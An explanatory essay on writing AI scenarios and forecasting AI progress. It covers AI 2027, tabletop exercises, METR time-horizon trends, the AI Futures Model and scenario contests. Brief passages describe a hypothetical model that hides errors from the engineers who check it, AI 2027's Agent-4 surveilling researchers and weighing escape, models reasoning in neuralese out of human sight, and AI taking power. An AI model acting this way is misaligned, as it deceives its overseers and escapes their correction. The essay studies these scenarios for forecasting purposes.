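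While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for regulation. The idea reappears in *AI 2027*, where in July 2027 trailing American companies demand rules to slow OpenBrain, but too late to succeed.

Here is an invented first draft of a short timeline:

1. In January 2028 an AI company called Northgate discovers that its newest model hides errors from the engineers who check its work.
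2. In February Northgate stops using the model and tells the government.
3. In March its two main rivals stop using their newest models as well.
4. In June all three companies agree on a safety test and resume work.

Each step sounds reasonable, but nothing causes step 3. One rival is eight weeks behind Northgate and could now overtake it, so the rival would probably carry on. Now that Northgate has stopped, it wants everyone else to stop too, so its chief executive would ask the government to make testing compulsory.

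The government now has to respond, and it employs nobody who can test such a model. The rival that is eight weeks behind offers to design the test. The other rival, a year behind, asks for strict rules because it has little to lose. In April the government adopts the first rival's test, which doesn't check for hidden errors, and that rival passes. Northgate is losing customers by then and restarts its model in May with the fault half fixed.

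The revised timeline begins with the same discovery but ends much worse. It also adds a decision about who designs the test. A writer who wants to keep the original ending has to supply a cause for it. For example, large customers might suspend their contracts with all three companies until an independent laboratory has tested the models.

People sometimes act against their interests out of loyalty, fear or error, so a story full of perfect strategists would also be unrealistic. The writer only needs to give a reason when characters act this way. Wei Dai, a reader of *AI 2027*, pointed out that Agent-4 seemed to have no reason to let the committee lock its shared memory, since it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could watch the researchers build their case against it. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at company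 politics, that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, and that an early escape attempt would be very risky. He also accepted that readers could count the objection against the slowdown ending.

### Playing the story with other people

A lone writer can make every character cooperate with the plot, but in a tabletop exercise different people control the characters. AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and works with 8 to 14 players. On its *About Us* page, the organization reports more than 30 runs, whose players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

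The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers start there because it is the last point that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but expect governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments barely react and the leading company takes power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

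These results are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is in reality, because the games start with a stolen model and a close race, and nobody at the table suffers if a player starts a war. The exercise is more useful as a source of ideas. In one game, players asked their AIs to invent a lie detector that works on people. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials daily about treaty violations, which made a treaty easier to agree on. The president also used the device to test his own staff's loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team hadn't been thinking about any of this before the game.

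The team considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario but decided to write its own. The slowdown ending still includes lie detection, which AI Futures Project lists as one of four ways to verify a treaty, adding that politicians would not want it.

Exercises take more effort than writing alone. *Rehearsing the Future*, an article about them, says that participants gain teamwork and confidence under pressure, but that most exercises happen in person, take hours and are demanding to organise. Designers also have to keep the starting point current. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance uses a version that begins in January 2028, when a company has built an AI that works like a remote employee.

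Intelligence Rising is an older role-play about a similar race. Its designers began with a free-form exercise in 2018, gave it firmer rules in 2019 and tested an online version in 2020. Players act for states, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game therefore covers the period leading up to advanced AI, most of which is already over when AI Futures Project's exercise begins.

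The three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising have published lessons from nearly four years of running it. They found that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

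Cyberattacks and pressure to race appear in both exercises, but this is weak evidence that they would appear in reality, because both exercises include a race by design. The lessons are also the facilitators' own observations, and they left the question of how the game affects its players to separate research.

### Choices for the author

An author first has to decide whether the timeline is a forecast. Kokotajlo once attended a writing workshop at AI Impacts, a small research group. Given the same task, some people described dated events starting from the present, as he did, while others wrote about a character's day in 2035. The second kind can be enjoyable and may show what a future feels like, but it doesn't explain how the world got there.

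AI Futures Project invented OpenBrain, the leading AI company in its scenario, to avoid singling out an existing company, and put its competitors three to nine months behind. DeepCent stands in for China's strong AI projects, including those of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. An author who invents companies avoids accusing a real one of things it hasn't done, but also loses facts that would constrain the story, such as a real company's safety commitments and its leaders' past behaviour. The author can keep the story checkable by giving a rule for matching invented companies to real ones, for instance that OpenBrain means whichever company has the most capable model at the time.

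For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 in the story, AI speeds up its own development, so those trends change and an error in one month affects all the later ones. AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year. The team considers a pace five times faster or slower plausible, so this could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

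Once the timeline reaches October 2027, the writers are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They continued because saying only that the AI finds some way to win would have lost much of the project's value. An author with a narrower purpose, such as planning a city's electricity supply for 2029, can stop earlier.

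**Where to branch.** The two endings of *AI 2027* split at one committee meeting, which votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Only two members vote differently, which makes the endings easy to compare, but both share the same events before October 2027. A reader who wants to know whether better security would have helped needs a branch in February, before China steals Agent-2. AI Futures Project invites other writers to branch wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

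*AI 2027* shows how confident its authors are through boxes that discuss uncertainty and notes about individual guesses. In one note, the authors admit they were not at all confident about the type of military contract OpenBrain signs, and chose a specific one only to be concrete. Kokotajlo was similarly unsure who would win the 2028 election.

The most useful box concerns "neuralese", a way for AI models to reason without writing their thoughts in words. In it, AI Futures Project explains why it expects companies to adopt neuralese by April 2027 and what else could have a similar effect. If the first automated researchers still think in mostly honest English, it adds, people would notice bad goals more easily and the story would be more optimistic. Readers then know which later events to doubt if neuralese doesn't arrive. But anyone who reads only the main story will miss this, because it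 presents wild guesses and well-supported trends in the same confident present tense.

### Objections to the storyline

AI Futures Project collected and answered the main criticisms a few weeks after publication. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, expected several companies to race closely rather than OpenBrain to lead alone. AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, even if only by a few months, and that a small lead would become a large gap in capabilities once AI sped up research. That gap depends on the speed-up being as large as in the scenario and on rivals being unable to copy the leader. The project later wrote a scenario around Harms's objection. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that a few companies seem to be competing for first place and gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind.

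*My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes a related objection to the race ending. It argues that only one side in the story gets extraordinary abilities from AI, and that a biological attack meant to kill everyone would be far less certain to succeed if the defenders had such abilities too. People in the story do have advanced AI by 2030, but the systems they rely on are working against them. So the objection is strongest against the earlier steps, in which both governments hand over so much to AI that no independent system remains to protect anyone.

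Several critics thought *AI 2027* underestimated China. Harms doubted that China would clearly fall behind or need to "wake up" (a phrase from a chapter title) in 2026. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained gave China a better chance of matching or overtaking America. AI Futures Project promised a fuller defence in a later post. The story attributes America's lead to chips. By August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. But in the slowdown ending, the two countries have AI of similar capability by December, so the American lead is less secure than the criticism suggests.

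Two critics disagreed with the story's account of public reaction. The host of AI Explained expected more anger than the story described about AI systems that can hack by themselves, while Harms thought the public would not take even very advanced AI seriously. AI Futures Project stood by its prediction that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on America's most important problem. It argued that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret and that the poll rarely moves much, since climate change had recently scored 1%. Harms also expected AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story, but the project replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24.

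The objection about bottlenecks matters most, because the whole timetable depends on fast research. Steve Newman called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. The takeoff forecast estimates that humans alone would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, but in the story it takes about one. Newman put the required speed-up at 250 times. If 1% of the work stayed at its old pace, the maximum speed-up would be 100 times. Reaching 250 would require that share to be less than 0.4%.

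AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once an AI system is better than the best humans at every part of AI research, slower humans no longer hold up any of the work. Experiments would still need computing power, and Greenblatt agreed that this could be a very important limit. He guessed that the best researchers get perhaps ten times as much from the same computing power as the median employee, and that a superhuman researcher might get 100 times as much as the best humans. This answers Newman's point about human tasks, but the 100-fold figure is extrapolated from a rough estimate of the differences between people to a level far beyond the human range, where nobody has data.

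Anton Leicht argued that factors outside the laboratory limit AI progress. AI companies need customers and public support to justify ever larger investments, and serving those customers uses computing power that could go to research. The project replied that the rapid phase would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations could satisfy investors for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without having made a product.

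Other critics thought that events unrelated to AI could delay it. Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. AI Futures Project answered that the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 17% setback is a delay of roughly six weeks. A writer called Yitzi imagined a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all slowing AI down. The project agreed that this could happen. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, a step-by-step story will leave out all of them because each is unlikely, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

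### The year in the title

The authors' median dates were later than 2027, partly because of possible shocks, but the title led some readers to take 2027 as the median. Kokotajlo told Sun that people sometimes thought the team was saying what would happen rather than giving its best guess, though he believed most readers didn't make this mistake.

AI Futures Project distinguishes the mode from the median in a footnote, but a box in the main text describes AI progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers to how fast AI improves once the acceleration is under way, not to when the acceleration begins. A reader could easily miss the difference, especially without opening the footnote.

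AI Futures Project added the distinction to the introduction of *AI 2027* in a note in November 2025. By then the scenario had been online for more than seven months, and almost a million people had visited it in the first few weeks. A second note, in December, gave an example of how far apart the dates could be. The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Eli Lifland's median for that milestone at publication was 2030.

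## Making quantitative forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters reach a figure such as Lifland's 2030 in four main ways, and many of them combine several:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past measurements and an assumption about the shape of the curve | A level on a future date, or the date of a chosen level |
| Explicit model | Estimates of computing power, staff and AI's help with research, linked by equations | A range of dates for several milestones |
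| Expert survey or panel | Researchers' answers to a questionnaire | A median answer and its spread |
| Forecasting platform or market | Probabilities or bets on a question with resolution criteria | An estimate that moves as people change their minds |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a way to forecast AGI by extrapolating only revenue. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, six years later, in late 2031. AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

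### Extrapolating the time horizon

AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do, and it considers METR's time horizon the best measure for that. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent succeeded in every run on a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

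*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

The choice makes a large difference within 18 months. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every *d* months reaches 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months:

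| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| August 2026 | 34 hours | 22 hours |
| February 2027 | 96 hours | 39 hours |
| August 2027 | 272 hours | 71 hours |

The figures in the last row equal 34 and nine working days of eight hours each. An AI company could hand over a substantial project in the first case and a large chore in the second.

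The starting point is even less certain than the doubling time. The 12-hour estimate is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Across that interval, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon of 120 to about 1,500 hours by August 2027, and a seven-month doubling time gives 32 to 392 hours. A horizon of 200 hours on that date would be compatible with both trends.

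In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not return to the slower rate within a year or two. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and he argued that they could not keep expanding it so quickly once it took up most of their training computation. But new models were still on the fast trend by April, so he and Lifland shortened their doubling times.

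METR warns against reading too much into its numbers. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people it times come to each task without background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee. Since May 2026 METR has also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, and both columns of the table pass 16 hours within three months.

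METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These show where the old tasks were too easy, but the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

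A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through the whole period combines easy doublings with hard ones.

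Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these charts greatly overstate what AI does in real research, based partly on figures OpenAI has published about its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. So the 50% horizon on this work was probably under four hours in October, well below what METR had measured in February.

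Part of the gap comes from a difference in measurement, because OpenAI's researchers, unlike METR's contractors, know the projects they work on. A lower horizon also matters less to a forecast than slower growth. If the true horizon is three hours instead of 12, progress is only two doublings behind, or eight months at the faster rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that the horizon at OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim covers a short period at one company, but it concerns the work that forecasters want to predict.

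### The dispute over the original AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*'s timelines supplement included a forecast that extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a superhuman coder. One version used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument for this curve is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make their time horizon infinite, and an ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity.

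Peter Johnson, a reader, pointed out that this curve barely depended on its starting point. He said the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it began with "a sloth with an abacus".

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. Starting from a one-hour horizon, AI needs 11 doublings to reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, which takes 34 months. Starting from 3.5 seconds, about a thousand times worse, AI needs ten more doublings but takes only 45 months in total, because the last doublings are the shortest. With a constant five-month doubling time, the lower starting point would add 50 months instead of ten.

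AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that did not work for arbitrary starting points, but said nobody should apply it to a sloth because neither the data nor the theory suggests superexponential growth at that level. It also said that a separate forecast, which estimated the gaps between benchmark success and real work, had influenced its views more and had much less of the problem.

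The reply answers the sloth objection, but a problem remains in ordinary use. If a large change in today's time horizon barely moves the forecast date, then the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR's measurements add less than a reader would think. AI Futures Project agreed that it should make the influence of the curve's shape clearer.

It later found other faults itself. The model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each software improvement tends to take more research than the last. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding.

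### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the old model with one that uses METR's time-horizon data, projections of a leading company's computing power and staff, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Only some of these values are based on data, and AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses that readers can change on a website.

The calculation uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. The model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need by extending METR's trend to the time horizon chosen for such a system. It then simulates the growth of effective compute. As AI improves, it speeds up software research, which raises effective compute further, but a shortage of computing power for experiments slows that research.

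Once coding is automated, progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The speed of the last stage, from there to superintelligence, depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of simulations using Lifland's estimates, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer.

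Because the inputs are uncertain, the program runs thousands of times with different values and produces a distribution of dates. With its inputs set to Lifland's medians, the model predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the *AI 2027* model, which had predicted January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from early research automation, and about one year each to revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the new allowance for experiments.

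Forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out automated chip production and the wider economy.

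METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model's complexity, since it has 33 parameters and METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 determines whether doublings of the time horizon become easier, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Johnson's objection therefore still applies to the new model, although readers can now see the assumption and vary it. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used a four-month doubling time, the date was 2030.

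In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted in August that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", including that no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is engineers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it, so a value of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up. The forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, so if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, one doubling makes them twice as fast and another makes them three times as fast.

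### The November 2026 update

The next revision followed an investigation that METR conducted inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to staff and unreleased results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees claimed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster.

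Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

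Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
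| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate in particular. The February date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, so it relies on a small part of a model that had just been badly wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

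The forecast also assumes that research taste will keep improving. Ten days later, METR found that its staff had no use for any of the AI-designed evaluations, which counts against that assumption. The forecast could still be right, because an AI that is poor at designing evaluations in November could be good at it a year later. But a forecaster who thinks judgement will improve more slowly than coding should expect a later date than the table gives.

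### Experts, crowds and definitions

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of people who publish AI research, the median respondent expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for "full automation of labour" moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, but was still 69 years after the other milestone. In early 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) described the 2023 survey as the latest large survey of experts.

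High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines outperform humans at every task. Accounts of the survey differ on what full automation means. Sarma and colleagues read it as including economic deployment, which could take decades after the technology works. AI Futures Project describes it as the point when all occupations become fully *automatable*. On that reading, the gap between the forecasts for the two milestones is strange. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job.

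The respondents may have imagined different obstacles when they read the word "occupations", or may not have thought closely about either question. Researchers' answers depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a certain year or the year by which it would reach a certain probability, which supports the second explanation. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years under a single definition. Reporting only "experts say 2047" leaves out most of the information in the survey.

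Forecasting platforms reduce ambiguity by publishing detailed criteria for how each question will be resolved. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On a market such as Manifold, traders bet, and the price serves as the estimate. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 40 cents, the estimated probability is about 40%. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

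Metaculus has separate questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for such thresholds had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria required robotics. These timelines are much shorter than those of the researchers in the survey, but the two groups answered different questions. A system could pass Metaculus's tests and still fail at some tasks covered by "every task".

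Detailed criteria sometimes fail to settle a forecasting question, so a person has to judge it. AI Futures Project has an even $100 bet with Diego Basch over whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028, and the two sides named Guillermo Rauch as the judge.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most AGI forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived, so nobody can yet say which method predicts AGI best. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, but so far that mostly means that Kurzweil's and Legg's dates resemble today's forecasts, which could be wrong.

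The dates in later forecasts of this type seem too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI, and gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Short-term forecasts are better evidence because events have already tested some of them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Within weeks the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

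Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would accelerate research. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. These forecasters follow AI closely for a living, so inattention cannot fully explain the predictions of slow progress in the 2023 survey.

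*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo had pushed back his median forecast for the automated coder during 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 he moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should make such revisions when evidence changes, but a planner who had based a budget on any one of these dates would soon have had to redo it.

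Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models have mostly moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Sarma and colleagues regard this shift as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the methods are only partly independent, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read many of the same benchmark results. A misleading benchmark could therefore shift all their forecasts in the same direction.

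### What a date leaves out

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027. One expects the company that builds it to tell the government and let outside experts test it before using it for research. The other expects the company to keep it secret until a foreign intelligence service has copied it. Their forecasts will receive the same score, but a security agency would need to act very differently in the two cases.

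The order of events matters too. A thief gets less if companies secure their models before automating research than if they do so six months afterwards. Separate forecasts for better security and automated research don't settle which comes first. Even if each has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, both could happen that year in either order, or only one could happen. A forecaster would have to ask about the order directly, but would first have to realise that it matters, and writing a scenario makes that easier.

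Sarma and colleagues also point out that telling an official an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether a particular policy would raise or lower that figure. Forecasters can instead ask conditional questions, such as how likely a superhuman AI researcher is by 2028 if the leading companies stop large training runs for six months. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the post that contains it calls for an industry-wide pause. A government considering that pause would also need a forecast of how long the pause would delay the milestone, and some account of what companies and other countries would do in the meantime.

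## Designing an open call for alternative timelines

An organisation that writes its own scenario asks only the questions that occur to its staff. An open call gives the task to outsiders, some of whom will notice things the staff missed. Readers sometimes do this without a prize. Beneath AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader complained that the American government never takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government already has the legal means, under the Defense Production Act, and that a politician who proposed a takeover would outflank everyone with a milder plan. A comment like this is free, but it leaves open who would run the companies and what China would do next. An open call pays people to work out those details.

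Finding omitted futures is only one reason to hold a call. Organisers may also want to learn where informed people disagree, discover new writers, or spread hopeful visions of the future. Each purpose needs different rules:

| Purpose | What entrants need | What judges should reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding omitted futures | A list of futures already covered, and freedom to change any premise | Differences that would change somebody's decision |
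| Exposing disagreement | Shared definitions and the same questions | A clear account of where the author disagrees and why |
| Recruiting authors | A short first entry, feedback and a byline | Promise, even in an unfinished piece |
| Spreading hopeful visions | A good outcome fixed in advance, and help in reaching the public | A future that readers want and can believe in |

A call can expose real disagreement only if entrants mean the same thing by AGI. An unsigned workshop template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, suggests a definition and gives everyone the same questions, such as who builds AGI first and how far behind the others are. Participants get 75 minutes to write their best guess and are told not to try to entertain anyone or prove a point. Twenty participants would spend a combined 25 hours writing. This format may suit an organiser who only wants to know where a group disagrees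 better than a prize would.

Purposes can also conflict. Judges looking for omitted futures should not know who wrote an entry, since a famous name may make a weak argument look stronger. An organiser who wants to recruit authors needs to know who they are, but can find out after the judges have finished scoring.

### AI 2027's bounties

With *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project announced a programme of bets and bounties. Anyone who disagreed with a forecast could propose a bet, and the project offered to pay for three other kinds of contribution:

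- $100 for finding an error;
- at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently;
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

The project named three existing works that would have met its standard for a scenario: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. These examples give authors a good idea of the expected length and ambition, but not of what the works did well, so authors can't tell whether the project most values realism, originality or good writing. The short version of the offer gives no deadline or judging criteria and refers readers elsewhere for more information.

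The website also doesn't make clear whether authors were competing with each other. The offer above is a bounty, which pays everyone who meets a standard. But the introduction to *AI 2027* mentions plans for "thousands in prizes to the best alternative scenarios", which sounds like a ranking. An author deciding whether to spend a month on an entry would want to know which system applied.

The amounts favour short criticism over long scenarios. A critic who spends five hours on an argument that changes an important forecast earns at least $50 an hour. An author who spends 100 hours on a scenario earns $25 an hour if it is certain to qualify, and can expect much less if it isn't. This makes sense if the project mainly wanted to correct its own forecasts, but the scenario bounty was low if it wanted a collection of rival timelines. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* took two months of half-time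 work, or roughly 160 hours, so $2,500 would have paid him less than $16 an hour.

There seems to be no public list of scenarios that earned the bounty. When Yitzi published the timeline in which several shocks slow AI down, AI Futures Project welcomed it as exactly what it had hoped for but mentioned no award. The project did promise money for criticism when Lifland and Kokotajlo announced a $500 bounty for the blogger titotal, who had found several mistakes in the timelines model, though they still disagreed with titotal on the core points.

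The project's announcement of *AI 2040* promises responses to comments and critiques but doesn't mention a prize. Through the *AI Futures Project* stream of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, the project has also offered to supervise people who write branches of *AI 2027* in which an important variable changes. A mentor can correct a bad premise in the first week, whereas a contest judge sees it only after the author has finished. But the mentor also chooses the participants and influences what they write, so mentoring is a poor way to find futures that the mentor would never have considered.

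### The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held a contest for hopeful futures. It advertised more than $100,000 in prizes, although the prizes listed in its announcement add up to at most $70,000. Entries had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with a set of ground rules. Under these rules, the year is 2045, AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming the world "sector by sector". Entries also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there has been no major war or other global catastrophe.

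The Institute required each entry to include a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one piece of data for every year, two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to 14 questions, and an original work of art, music or video. The questions covered how the imagined world kept AGI safe, how it avoided an arms race, and how long its richest and poorest people live.

The contest received about 150 entries, according to Jackson Wagner, one of the twenty finalists. That is a good response to such demanding requirements. Several readers had said the artwork requirement would put them off because they could write but not draw, and one suggested that the Institute hire an illustrator for the finalists instead. Others defended the requirement because written fiction doesn't appeal to many people. That reasoning fits a contest meant to reach the public, but the Institute also wanted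 policy ideas, and for that purpose the requirement mostly excluded people who might have had good ones.

One reader raised a more serious objection, that no story could both obey the ground rules and be plausible. The reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes far greater than the rules allowed. An organiser replied that the Institute wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting. It had kept most of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time, and had not claimed that this was the most likely future.

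Another reader defended the rules. Suppose AI first doubles the world economy in eight years and then doubles it again in two. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the normal rate. If AGI means the technology that exists when growth reaches 9%, and this happens halfway through the first doubling, six years pass before the second doubling is complete. Five years after AGI arrives, the world could therefore still look fairly familiar. This argument holds only if the acceleration is slow and AGI is defined loosely, so the rules excluded the futures that many AI researchers at the time considered most likely.

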